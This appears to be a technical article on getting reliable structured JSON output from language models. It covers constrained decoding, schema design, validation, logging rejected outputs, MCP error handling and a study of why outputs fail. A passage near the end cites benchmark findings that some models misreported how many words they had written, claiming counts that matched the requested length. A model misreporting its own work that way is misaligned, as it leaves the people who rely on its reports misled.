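Executable accuracy changed little overall, but the change varied widely between models. It fell by 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 12.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For SmolLM2-1.7B it rose by about 16 points, because that model often produced broken JSON without the constraint. The effect also depended on the type of problem. On the key-tracking problems, 98.7% of the prompt-only outputs were already valid, so the constraint could fix few outputs, and accuracy fell from 29.0% to 16.5%. On true-or-false logic problems, executable accuracy rose from 27.2% to 33.3%.

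In a separate experiment imitating a tool call, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar objects. Prompting and constrained generation both produced valid objects every time, but executable accuracy was 91.5% with prompting and 48.0% under the constraint. Of the 104 failures under the constraint, 102 had only a wrong duration. In one, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo and the model wrote `"duration_minutes": 180`. The schema required only a whole number of at least 1, so 180 was valid.

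Masking alone can't explain this drop. A decoder that permits everything the schema permits never blocks a token in a valid output, so a model that writes valid outputs without the mask should write the same ones with it. With random sampling, constrained and unconstrained outputs can differ only as often as the unconstrained model breaks the schema, which it never did in this test.

Something else must have differed. The decoder may have been stricter than the schema, for example by fixing the order of members. The prompts may also have differed. The prompt Ray prints names none of the object's arguments, yet all 200 prompt-only outputs used exactly the required names, so the prompt-only method probably had fuller instructions. Ray treats the harm as a property of the whole serving system, including the prompt and the decoding software. The calendar result is a good reason to test that system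 on real cases, but it doesn't show that a correct mask ruins valid answers.

Cao and colleagues provide direct evidence that an overly strict decoder can do this much damage. On 2,495 function-calling tasks, they compared a decoder that fixed the order of members with one that allowed any order. All outputs were valid under both decoders. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 81.6% for the diffusion model LLaDA2.2 and from 37.3% to 81.6% for DiffusionGemma when the models could choose the order. The prompts also differed between the conditions, but when decoding was unconstrained, changing the prompt changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

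### Larger models

Even the largest model Ray tested, with 3 billion parameters, fell from 39.0% to 23.7% accuracy under an answer-only schema. Ray does not claim that the same holds for larger models.

The evidence on those models is more favourable. Geng and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on two reasoning tasks and a set of school mathematics problems, and every framework matched or beat the unconstrained model on every task. With Guidance, the mathematics score rose from 80.1% to 83.8%, and scores on the two reasoning tasks each rose by about 3 points. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested several models on 99 JSON tasks, and all of them did best when the decoder enforced the schema.

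*The Structured Output Benchmark* tested three commercial models on 115 tasks in which the model had to extract values from audio material. The first condition put the schema in the prompt, and the second also asked the provider to enforce it. These are the results from *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026):

| Model | Correct values | Outputs that passed the JSON check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% → 17.3% | 86.9% → 80.8% |
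| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% → 27.0% | 86.0% → 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% → 21.2% | 77.3% → 86.9% |

Enforcement barely affected the values, but the sample is small and the tasks were hard for all three models, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The second column is more surprising, since no model reached 100% with enforcement on, and GPT-5.4 did worse.

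Model size is probably not the only reason for the contrast with Ray's results. Geng and colleagues used a schema with a `reasoning` member before the `answer`, so the model could work through the problem inside the object. Ray's main schema had no room for this. In a smaller experiment with four small models, Ray compared other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Executable accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 24.5% |
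| Schema with an answer only | 26.8% |
| Schema with an explanation and an answer | 36.5% |
| Free reasoning first, then a separate step that packages the answer | 40.7% |

Ray draws the rule "reason free, constrain late" from this, but treats it as design guidance to check on each system because there were only 20 examples per type of task. An earlier dispute centred on the same issue. In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that format restrictions significantly reduced performance. In *Say What You Mean*, published on the blog of .txt, the company behind Outlines, Kurt (2024) defended structured generation and blamed the loss on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. A team that places `reason` first in the refund schema, or lets the model reason before the constrained part begins, avoids the design that did worst.

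### Training a model to conform

Training changes the model's own probabilities. In the five-token example, a model that had learned the shop's vocabulary would put most of its 0.65 on `decline`, so a mask would change little and retries would rarely be needed.

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn manufacturing records into JSON. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, on 20,000 examples. Then they fine-tuned it on 10,000 worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The first stage took about 20 hours on eight high-end processors, and the second took about 3 hours on one.

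One part of the reward compares the model's object with a reference object. It averages the fraction of members that match and the ratio of the two objects' lengths. This average penalizes a single serious error only weakly. If the refund agent requested 4,500 cents instead of 1,800 and got its other four members right, it would score (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9 out of 1.

On a test of 6,500 records, the trained model filled in 62.4% of fields correctly on average, compared with 41.4% for the far larger DeepSeek R1 and 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its rate of extraneous or malformed text was 0.3%, compared with about 11% for both of the others. The comparison favours the trained model because it was trained on this kind of task. Even so, more than a third of its fields were wrong or missing.

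A validator can also supply the training reward, as in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes that paper's validator as fine-grained and reports better schema adherence. Either way, the trained model still only tends to conform, so OpenAI both trains its models on schemas and constrains their output.

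### The warnings that disappear

A structural rejection often indicates a problem beyond the format. If an unconstrained model writes `deny`, the rejection shows the team that its prompt doesn't explain the permitted actions, while a rejected value of 90,000 shows that a customer has a claim above the limit. Constrained decoding keeps these rejections out of the log, but their causes may remain.

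The `version` member also can no longer reveal an outdated prompt, because a decoder that enforces version 2 makes the model write 2 whichever version the prompt describes.

The schema may also allow no truthful answer. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. If a customer writes only to ask about opening hours, version 2 lets the refund agent return `escalate` instead of inventing values, but the model still has to choose it.

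A list of permitted values stops a model from inventing values, but the model can still choose the wrong one. The developers of Jev, a model that produces only structured output, call it immune to hallucination. Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, objects that Jev could still pick "red" from a list of permitted colours for the sky.

A team that runs its own model can replace part of the lost signal by logging how much probability the mask removes. *Repair, Not Improvement* measures this quantity as 1 − Z, which is 0.50 in the five-token example. If the value at `action` is high, the team could flag the refund for review even though the output is valid. A team that uses a provider's service may not have access to this value, but it can run a small share of cases without the constraint, leave their effects unapplied, and count how many outputs the validator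 rejects. Ray similarly recommends measuring prompt-only JSON before constraining the same object.

### Why constrained output still needs validation

An agent that moves money should keep its validator, even though OpenAI lists not having to validate or retry badly formatted responses as a benefit of its feature. The provider's decoder may not enforce every keyword, so a `reason` of 10,000 characters could arrive from either company. Open-source decoders can permit outputs that the schema forbids, as the XGrammar audit found. The validator also still works if the shop changes providers or temporarily switches to a model without constrained decoding.

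Boundary rules also have to run after generation. Verma notes that JSON Schema has no equivalent for custom checks, such as whether two members agree, so a decoder can't enforce them. The four refund rules also depend on the shop's database.

Truncation needs particular care because a repair tool can hide it. Suppose the model reaches its token limit halfway through an amount, and the text ends with `"amount_cents": 18`. The parser rejects the text because the closing braces are missing, but some teams use a repair library that adds them. Since `amount_cents` is the last member of the refund object, the repaired object is complete and conforms to the schema, and the shop refunds 18 cents instead of 1,800. The orchestrator can prevent this by checking why the model stopped and rejecting any incomplete response before it reaches a repair tool.

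## Recording a rejection as an event

When an orchestrator rejects an output, the wording of the error can determine whether the agent recovers. Caldeira (2026) demonstrated this with a fictitious bank in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, an article published by the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group for open agent standards. The bank requires an approval code for any transfer above 10,000 dollars. An agent's request to transfer 12,500 dollars without a code goes to two versions of the transfer tool.

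The "legacy" version states the rule only in the descriptions of the tool's arguments, so its schema accepts the request. The bank's ledger then refuses it, and the agent receives the words "transfer rejected". The "strict" version puts the rule in the schema:

```json
"if": {
  "properties": { "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 10000 } },
  "required": ["amount"]
},
"then": { "required": ["compliance_approval_code"] }
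```

Here a validator refuses the request before it reaches the ledger, and the error includes the name of the missing field. The agent copies the code from the user's prompt and tries again. The program logged these results:

| | Legacy | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| First response | `transfer rejected` | `(root): 'compliance_approval_code' is a required property` |
| Kind of error logged | Opaque | Invalid parameters |
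| Repair attempts | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer completed | No | Yes |

Both versions kept the illegal transfer out of the ledger, so the strict contract helped the agent recover but made the bank no safer. This single constructed example doesn't measure how often models recover. Caldeira deliberately left the code out of the first call, because a capable model would often have included it. The orchestrator also retries only after errors it recognises as schema failures, so the legacy version could never have led to a repair attempt.

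The strict schema also requires the code to equal a constant, `CMP-DEMO-2026`. This check doesn't prove that anyone approved the transfer, since the agent can read the string in the schema and the prompt. Caldeira calls the constant a placeholder and expects a production server to verify the approval itself. The bank would need a boundary rule that looks up the approval and confirms that it covers this amount and this account.

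An error message helps the model repair one call. The team running the agent needs a fuller record because they may have to work out weeks later what failed and why.

### The fields of the event

Suppose the refund agent handles the broken lamp under version 2 of the schema and writes the amount in dollars, as `18.50`. The orchestrator logs this event, shown here with shortened hashes:

```json
{
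  "event": "output.rejected",
  "event_id": "rej-000481",
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:42:17.318Z",
  "task_id": "case-7731",
  "attempt": 1,
  "trace_id": "7c1e04d95ab84f3e9d20b6a8f1537ce4",
  "model": "example-model-2026-10-15",
  "prompt_version": 14,
  "schema_version": 2,
  "schema_hash": "4be19c07a2d5",
  "stage": "schema_check",
  "code": "schema_error",
  "keyword": "type",
  "output_location": "/amount_cents",
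  "schema_location": "/oneOf/0/properties/amount_cents/type",
  "rule_id": null,
  "facts": null,
  "raw_output_ref": "rejected-outputs/rej-000481",
  "raw_output_hash": "d07f5a3e916b",
  "next": "retry"
}
```

| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| `time`, `task_id`, `attempt` | Put the attempts on one case in order |
| `trace_id` | Finds the related model and tool calls in other monitoring data |
| `model`, `prompt_version` | Show whether rejections began with a new model or prompt |
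| `schema_version`, `schema_hash` | Identify the exact schema |
| `stage`, `code` | Identify the check that refused the output and the kind of failure |
| `keyword`, `output_location`, `schema_location` | Locate a schema failure |
| `rule_id`, `facts` | Identify a failed boundary rule and the values it used |
| `raw_output_ref`, `raw_output_hash` | Lead to a protected copy of the output and expose any later change to it |
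| `next` | Records what the orchestrator decided to do |

The orchestrator fills in every field itself. It should take the model's name from the provider's response, because the name in the request may be an alias that the provider later points at a newer model. The schema's hash exposes an edit that someone made without raising the version number.

The raw output has to be the model's exact text. Parsing turns `18.50` into 18.5, which removes the best clue that the model wrote the amount in dollars. An output that fails to parse leaves no object to store.

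A schema rejection is easy to reproduce, since validation depends only on the output and the schema. Boundary rules depend on data that changes, so the event must keep the values that the rule looked up. If the agent requests 18,000 cents for an order that cost 4,500, these fields are different:

```json
"stage": "boundary_rules",
"code": "rule_breach",
"rule_id": "refund-exceeds-payment",
"facts": { "requested_cents": 18000, "paid_cents": 4500 },
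"next": "escalate"
```

If someone later corrects the payment record to 18,000 cents, the rule would accept the request when rerun. Only `facts` would show why the orchestrator had rejected it.

### How the validator supplies the locations

Draft 2020-12 defines a standard form for a validator's results. According to JSON Schema's schema for that form, a result can contain these fields:

- `valid` is true or false.
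- `instanceLocation` is the place in the output, written as a path such as `/amount_cents`.
- `keywordLocation` is the path the validator took through the schema to the keyword.
- `absoluteKeywordLocation` is the full address of the keyword.
- `error` is a message for people.

The two keyword locations differ when a schema uses `$ref`. If a refund has a badly formatted order number, `keywordLocation` is `/oneOf/0/properties/order_id/$ref/pattern`, which shows that the failure occurred in the refund branch. The absolute location ends in `#/$defs/order_id/pattern`, where a programmer would edit the pattern.

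Validators can return these results in four formats because users wanted different amounts of detail (JSON Schema, 2022). `flag` gives only pass or fail, so a rejection event needs at least `basic`, which gives a flat list of errors. `detailed` arranges the errors in a condensed hierarchy that follows the schema, and `verbose` gives the whole hierarchy.

Even a flat list needs some interpretation when the schema contains `oneOf`. For the single mistake of writing `18.50`, a validator that reports everything would list all of these failures:

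| Location in output | Location in schema | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| `/amount_cents` | `/oneOf/0/properties/amount_cents/type` | Not an integer |
| `/action` | `/oneOf/1/properties/action/const` | Not `decline` |
| `/action` | `/oneOf/2/properties/action/const` | Not `escalate` |
| The whole object | `/oneOf/2/required` | No `cause` |
| `/action`, `/order_id`, `/amount_cents` | `/unevaluatedProperties` | No successful branch declares these members |

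Only the error at `/amount_cents` describes the mistake. The orchestrator can find it by keeping the errors from the branch whose `action` matches the output. If the orchestrator sent the model all the errors, one about `decline` might lead the model to turn down a valid claim.

Not every validator uses the standard format. The Python library jsonschema, for example, has its own error objects. JSON Schema's planned successor also replaces the four formats with three, called `flag`, `list` and `hierarchical`. The event above copies the locations into its own fields, so the shop can change validators without changing its log format.

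### Separate codes for separate failures

A failed refund attempt can have at least seven causes, which call for different responses:

| Code | What happened | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `model_refusal` | The model declined to answer | The provider's refusal field or stop reason |
| `truncated` | The model reached its token limit | The provider's stop reason |
| `timeout` | The model sent no complete reply in time | The orchestrator's clock |
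| `parse_error` | The reply is complete but is not JSON | The parser |
| `schema_error` | The JSON breaks the schema | The validator |
| `rule_breach` | The output breaks a boundary rule | The rule's code |
| `business_refusal` | The payment provider declined a request that had passed every check | The provider's response |

Checking the stop reason before parsing lets the orchestrator log truncated outputs, plain-text refusals and malformed JSON under separate codes, since all three fail to parse. If it parsed first, it would log them all as `parse_error`, and the team might rewrite its formatting instructions when it only needed to raise the token limit.

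You can usually learn little about the agent from a `business_refusal`. If the customer has closed the card account, the payment provider will decline even a correct request. The legacy bank tool returns the same "transfer rejected" message for a missing code and for insufficient funds, so nobody can tell from the message whether the agent made a mistake.

Sometimes a check can't finish because the order database is down or the validator times out. The orchestrator still must not pay, but there is no evidence that the output was wrong, so this case needs a different code, such as `check_unavailable`. A timeout on the payment call isn't a rejection either, because the refund may have gone through even though its record is still pending.

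### Writing the event first

A rejected refund moves no money, but the orchestrator may then call the model again, write to the customer or put the case in a person's queue. It should log the rejection before doing any of these. Dos Santos Filho calls this principle "trace-first", and ESAA's `output.rejected` event serves the same purpose as the event above.

If the orchestrator called the model again before logging the rejection, a crash between the two steps would leave no record of the failed attempt. After restarting, the orchestrator would number the next attempt 1, so the case could exceed its retry budget. If that attempt succeeded, the log would show a refund that succeeded on the first attempt.

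Because the orchestrator writes the event before it acts, `next` can record only what it decided to do. The orchestrator records the result in a later event with the same `task_id` and leaves the old entry unchanged. An operator can find interrupted cases by searching for tasks whose last event has `"next": "retry"`. If the log is unavailable, the orchestrator should hold the case until it can write again.

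A business refusal arrives only after the orchestrator has sent the payment request, but the pending refund record is already in place by then.

### How the Model Context Protocol reports errors

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers tools, each with a JSON Schema for its arguments, and a client on the agent's side calls them. If the shop's payment tool runs on an MCP server, the server may also reject a call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines two ways for the server to report the rejection.

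A protocol error means that something is wrong with the request itself or with the server. The tool may not exist, for example:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
  "error": { "code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: refund_order" }
}
```

A tool execution error is an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. It covers invalid arguments, failed calls to other services and business errors:

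```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "amount_cents must be a whole number of cents" }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

In MCP, a schema violation can produce either a protocol error or a tool execution error. A call that omits the tool's name breaks the schema for MCP messages and produces a protocol error, while a refund call without `amount_cents` breaks the tool's own schema and produces a tool execution error.

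The type of error affects whether it reaches the model. Under the specification, clients should pass tool execution errors to the model and may also pass on protocol errors, which models are less likely to fix. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the official TypeScript library, describes a protocol error as one that never reaches the model.

An earlier version of the specification was ambiguous about invalid arguments. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) proposed the current rule and described what happened when servers used protocol errors instead. The coding tool Cursor would typically send a flight-booking tool a past date in 2024, then repeat the same call three times because it did not receive the reason for the failure. The proposal gives no measurements, but the problem persisted. In May 2026, blackwell-systems (2026) submitted a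 fix for a server that returned error −32603 with no message when it received a number instead of a repository owner's name.

`isError` doesn't distinguish a schema error from a business refusal. Caldeira's orchestrator identifies schema errors by the form of their text, so a change of wording in the validation library could break it. A more reliable method is to send a code in `_meta`, a field that Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) provides for additional metadata:

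```json
"_meta": { "com.example.shop/code": "schema_error" }
```

Caldeira recommends using opaque errors only for business refusals. The specification instead includes business errors among those that should help the model correct itself. Its approach is better for a refund agent, which must be told that the old account has closed before it can ask the customer for another card.

Ordinary monitoring can also miss tool execution errors. Both of the bank's rejections returned HTTP 200, the success code, so a dashboard that counts failed web requests would have shown neither. Under the specification, timeouts inside the client have no code, and developers should make them impossible to mistake for server errors.

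Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) confirms that, as of the 28 July 2026 release, tool schemas may use any Draft 2020-12 keyword. The shop could therefore publish version 2 of its refund schema unchanged, including `oneOf` and `unevaluatedProperties`. Implementations must not fetch remote `$ref` targets automatically, and they should limit schema depth or validation time.

The same release removed the ability to resume a broken response stream. If the connection fails, the client has to send the request again under a new ID. Message IDs therefore can't link the attempts on one refund, so the event needs its own `task_id`.

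### What OpenTelemetry provides

MCP's July release also deprecated the protocol's own logging feature, with OpenTelemetry as one suggested replacement. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Much of its data consists of spans, which are timed records of single operations such as a model call. Its conventions for generative AI define standard names for details such as the model, the number of tokens and the tool.

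None of these conventions specifically covers rejected outputs. The closest is the `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, which records an evaluator's judgement of an output. The shop could emit one with the name `refund_schema`, the label `fail` and a short explanation. It should leave the event's `error.type` field empty, because that field is for failures of the evaluator itself.

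Other conventions cover some of the remaining codes:

- An optional event with the details of a model call includes the reason the model stopped, which helps to identify refusals and truncation.
- OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI exceptions* defines an event for timeouts, rate limits and other errors that stop a call from completing. It doesn't fit a call that succeeded and returned a bad amount.
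- OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool, with an `error.type` that suits a business refusal. An output that the orchestrator rejects beforehand produces no such span, because the tool never runs.

The shop would have to add its own attributes for the schema version, the failing keyword and the two locations. It would also need its own code for MCP errors. In a bug report on FastMCP, the server library that Caldeira used, strawgate explains that the MCP conventions set `error.type` to `tool_error` whenever `isError` is true. A misspelt argument and a closed card account would therefore have the same `error.type`. At the time of the bug report, FastMCP did not set `error.type` at all.

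The names may still change. The conventions have the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that this repository had published no official release by 21 August. A team that uses the names should record which version it follows.

Many operators configure OpenTelemetry to keep only a sample of their spans, which would lose some rejections. The shop's own log should therefore hold the complete event, with `trace_id` linking it to any spans that were kept. MCP reserves a `traceparent` key in `_meta` that carries this ID to the tool's server, so the server's records can include it too.

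### What logs and error messages can reveal

A rejected output may contain more private data than an accepted one. If the agent includes a card number in a field the schema doesn't declare, validation keeps the number from reaching the payment tool, but logging the raw output would expose it to anyone who can read the log. OpenTelemetry's conventions omit prompts and outputs by default. For production systems that handle sensitive data, they recommend storing the content elsewhere and recording a reference to it.

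The `raw_output_ref` field follows this advice. The shop can give a few employees access to the stored outputs and delete each output after, say, 30 days, while keeping the event for long-term counts. That would be harder if the text were in a log whose entries nobody may change. If outputs are short and predictable, someone could guess the text and check whether its hash matches. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this.

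Private data can also enter the event through fields that look harmless. When a `reason` is too long, jsonschema includes its full text in the error message, so the refund event has no field for that message. The location can include a member name that the model chose and the schema doesn't declare. The orchestrator should replace such names with a fixed label before logging them.

Error messages create a different risk, because the agent may repeat them to a customer. When a value doesn't match a `const`, jsonschema includes the expected value in its message. If the bank returned that message after an agent invented an approval code, the agent would receive the correct code. Unexpected exceptions can reveal even more, such as a table name or server address in a database exception. Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library turns an exception thrown by a tool into text that the model reads.

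One precaution is to omit the error's location in the schema from the record. In *new proposed output format*, a discussion on GitHub, the developer of a validator describes a format that gives only the error and its location in the data. This format suits unpublished schemas. If the schema is already in the model's prompt, naming a missing field reveals nothing new.

Boundary rules need purpose-written messages. Suppose the shop requires a photo of the damage for refunds above 2,000 cents. The message "Refunds above 2,000 cents need a photo" would help an honest customer, but a dishonest one would learn from it that a claim for 1,999 cents needs no photo. "Ask the customer for a photo of the damage" gives the agent enough to continue, and the threshold stays in the event's `facts`.

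## Finding out why outputs are rejected

Suppose the refund agent's log contains 200 rejections from the past week. The model may be writing amounts in dollars, the limit on `reason` may be too low, or someone may have broken the prompt while editing it. Each fault needs a different repair, and the team cannot tell from the total alone which one it has. The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from Verma, who put schemas in the prompts of nine models.

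### What Verma counted

In August 2026 Verma ran questions through a three-step pipeline. The first step finds the people, places and other things in a question and gives each an identifier, such as `manchester_united`. The second gathers facts about them, and the third writes an answer. The questions came from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and FinanceBench, a set about company finances.

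Each step had its own schema, written in Pydantic, a Python validation library. The prompt contained the schema and asked for only JSON. When Pydantic rejected an output, the program sent the error back to the model and allowed up to three more attempts. Of the 3,997 attempts in the main results, 1,126 failed.

A program then put each failed output in one category. It first checked the raw text for a Markdown fence (lines of three backticks before and after the code), introductory prose or a copied schema. If it found none of these, it used Pydantic's error to choose the category.

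| Category | Failures | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence | 681 | 60.5% | Put the JSON inside a fence |
| Length | 263 | 23.4% | Broke a length limit |
| Pattern | 126 | 11.2% | Wrote an identifier that did not match the pattern |
| Copied schema | 38 | 3.4% | Returned schema keywords such as `properties` |
| Prose | 9 | 0.8% | Wrote an introduction before the JSON |
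| Unlisted value | 8 | 0.7% | Used a value outside the permitted list |
| Parse error | 1 | 0.1% | Returned nothing |

The empty reply had used all 4,096 tokens the program allowed. It was probably truncated, but Verma had not logged why the model stopped and so could not confirm this.

Verma wrote the program and was the only person who checked its labels. In a first check, Verma agreed with the program's labels on 140 of 144 outputs, but could see each label while deciding. In a blind check, Verma agreed with 69 of 100. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Verma could not confirm by eye that a text was too long, though the validator had counted its characters. The blind result is therefore a poor measure of the program's accuracy on length, but it suggests that a team should not diagnose length failures by reading outputs.

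### One rate, several causes

The failure rates ranged from 3.5% to 66.1%:

| Model | Failed attempts | Most common failure | Share of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Markdown fence | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Markdown fence | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Copied schema | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Length | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Pattern | 66.7% |
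| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Pattern | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Length | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Pattern | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Pattern | 88.9% |

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed at similar rates, but each for a different reason. A team using GPT-4o would change how the prompt presents the schema. A team using Sonnet 4.6 would look at the length limits, and one using GPT-4o mini would look at the rule for identifiers. The shares near the bottom of the table are less certain because GPT-5.6 Sol failed only nine times.

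Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Across all models, 28.2% of attempts failed, but excluding Haiku, 9.3% did. The most common failure was fenced output, which only two of the nine models produced. Haiku wrote 640 of the 681 fenced outputs, and Sonnet 5 wrote the other 41.

The reasons for rejection also depend on the task. Sonnet 5 failed on about 21% of attempts on each set of questions. Fences made up 81.4% of its failures on the general questions but 25.0% on the financial ones, where length was the largest category at 41.7%.

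Retries distort the total further, because each failure adds another attempt. Haiku failed on 66.1% of attempts but completed 142 of its 166 runs. It needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, when three would have been enough if every step had succeeded on the first try. Counting only first attempts avoids this distortion. Across all models, 75.7% of first attempts passed.

A single category can have several causes. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, found that some small models copied the schema because it contained `$defs`. These models broke the required format in 2–3% of cases when the schema was flat and in 68–69% when it contained `$defs`. The remedy was to write out each definition where the schema uses it. The refund schema keeps the order number in `$defs`, so a shop using a small model could write out that definition in the copy of the schema it puts in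 the prompt. But `$defs` cannot explain why GPT-4o copied the schema in Verma's study, because it did so only in the answer step, the only one of the three steps whose schema has no `$defs`.

Verma's rates apply to one author's schemas and two companies' models, and they predate newer models such as Claude Opus 5. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese recruitment benchmark, 98.4% of Opus 5's replies parsed as JSON, though the parser accepted JSON inside code fences. Old faults can also return in newer models. Sonnet 4.6 wrote no fences in 502 attempts, but its successor, Sonnet 5, wrote them in 41 of 313.

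### Faults beneath a fence

Verma removed the fences from the 681 stored outputs and validated the JSON inside. Only 327 (48.0%) passed. The other 354 had a second fault, which was a length violation in all but 27 cases. So 590 outputs in total broke a length limit, more than twice the 263 in the category table.

Pydantic normally reports every error it finds. An example in Pydantic's *Error Handling* lists five errors for a single object, each with a type and a location. But output wrapped in a code fence isn't valid JSON, so parsing fails before Pydantic can check any fields, and it reports only a syntax error.

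Later checks also miss problems in outputs that an earlier check has rejected. Verma's schemas included custom checks that compare members, for example whether a stated number of facts equals the number in the list. These checks found no violations, but 1,122 of the 1,126 failed outputs never reached them. The refund agent's boundary rules also run only on outputs that conform to the schema. If the shop fixes a common schema error, more outputs will reach the rules, and the count of `rule_breach` events may rise even though the model has become no worse.

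Only two models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku, wrapped outputs in code fences. Removing the fences would have made 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced outputs valid, but only 290 of Haiku's 640, because the others had further errors.

The hidden faults also affected the retries. Haiku put a fence around all 475 of its first attempts. After receiving the error, it produced 240 valid outputs on the second attempt and 165 with another fence, and it wrote no fences after that. In the end 451 of the 475 steps succeeded. The other 24 used up all four attempts, and every one of them ended on a length limit. In each case the same member had been too long from the first attempt to the last. For 23 of the 24, the sequence was:

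| Attempt | Output | Error sent to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fenced, with a text over the limit | Invalid JSON |
| 2 | Fenced, with a text over the limit | Invalid JSON |
| 3 | No fence, with a text over the limit | Text too long |
| 4 | No fence, with a text over the limit | None, since no attempts remained |

The model thus had one chance to correct the length after an error message reported it. Across the study, 354 of 1,101 retry messages reported only a syntax error when the output had a second fault. Verma proposes removing the fence before validating so that the message can report both faults, but did not test whether this would save any attempts. It might not save many, because the limits had been in the prompt from the start and a fault can persist after a message reports it. In one run, GPT-4o mini broke an identifier pattern on its last three attempts although the error messages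 contained the pattern.

Hidden faults can also make a better prompt look worse. Verma gave Haiku a prompt with one example of correct formatting and one of incorrect formatting. With this prompt, 25.0% of attempts had a fence, compared with 49.0% under the original. Recorded length failures were higher, at 22.7% compared with 14.4%, but when violations hidden beneath fences were included, the rates were 36.9% with the new prompt and 37.8% with the original. Fewer fences could explain the higher recorded rate without any change in the model's writing, because they leave more of the long texts visible. The two groups differed in size, date and questions, so Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt is better.

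### Changing the schema and keeping the output

If rejections fall after a team relaxes a limit, the cause may be the new limit or a change in the model's outputs. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways of testing such a change. Re-scoring applies a changed check to stored outputs, while re-generation produces new outputs after a change earlier in the pipeline, such as to the prompt. Re-scoring isolates the effect of the check exactly, because the outputs stay the same.

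Verma applied this method to 178 outputs from Sonnet 4.6, of which 28 had failed. The revised schema raised three length limits, one from 250 characters to 1,000, one from 400 to 800 and one from 400 to 1,200. All 18 outputs that had failed on length now passed, and no valid output became invalid. The remaining ten had broken a pattern, used an unlisted value or begun with prose.

A fresh run under the revised schema had a failure rate of 7.4%, compared with 5.6% for the revalidated stored outputs. Revalidation cannot predict a live rate precisely, partly because the 18 outputs would have passed under the looser limits, so the retries that followed them would not have happened. Putting new limits in the prompt may also change what the model writes.

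Relaxing a rule helps only if it addresses the fault. When Verma's pipeline asked for the identifier of a street address, a GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue`, but the pattern `^[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}$` requires a letter at the start. Verma changed the pattern to allow a digit there and reran two GPT-5.6 models. Identifiers rejected for starting with a digit fell from four to none, but those rejected for being too long rose from four to ten. The `{2,30}` still limited identifiers to 31 characters, and the validator reported both faults as pattern failures. These numbers are too small to show that the change made identifiers longer, but they do show why a length limit belongs in `maxLength`, where exceeding it produces a separate error.

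The refund shop can revalidate only the outputs it has kept. If it deletes raw outputs after 30 days, it has to run the test within that time.

### Setting a length limit from data

Sonnet 4.6's rejected outputs were usually only slightly over the length limits. Rejected answers had 417 to 500 characters against a limit of 400, and rejected notes had 251 to 315 against a limit of 250. Verma had set the limits slightly below the lengths the model sometimes wrote, so validation rejected usable text.

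To replace its guessed 500-character limit on `reason`, the shop should measure the length of every `reason` in its stored outputs, including rejected outputs and those inside fences. Measuring only accepted reasons would be misleading, since none of them can exceed 500 characters. If 99% of all reasons have fewer than 640 characters, a limit of 700 would accept ordinary reasons and still reject runaway text. If the limit reflects a real need, such as the width of a database column, the team has to get shorter text from the model or change the database.

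The limit in the prompt affects the lengths the team measures. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), replies stayed close to limits of 50 to 200 words. With a limit of 1,000 words, the average length ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the shop raises its limit in both the prompt and the schema, the reasons may get longer. It could instead keep the limit at 500 in the prompt and enforce 700 in the schema, which gives the model room for error without encouraging longer text.

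Length limits need some leeway because models can misjudge how much they have written. In *LIFEBench* (2025), older models were asked to count the words in their own replies. In several cases, a model exceeded a short limit and reported a count that was too low. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported counts that matched the requested length even when its replies were a different length.

### Many rejections from one defect

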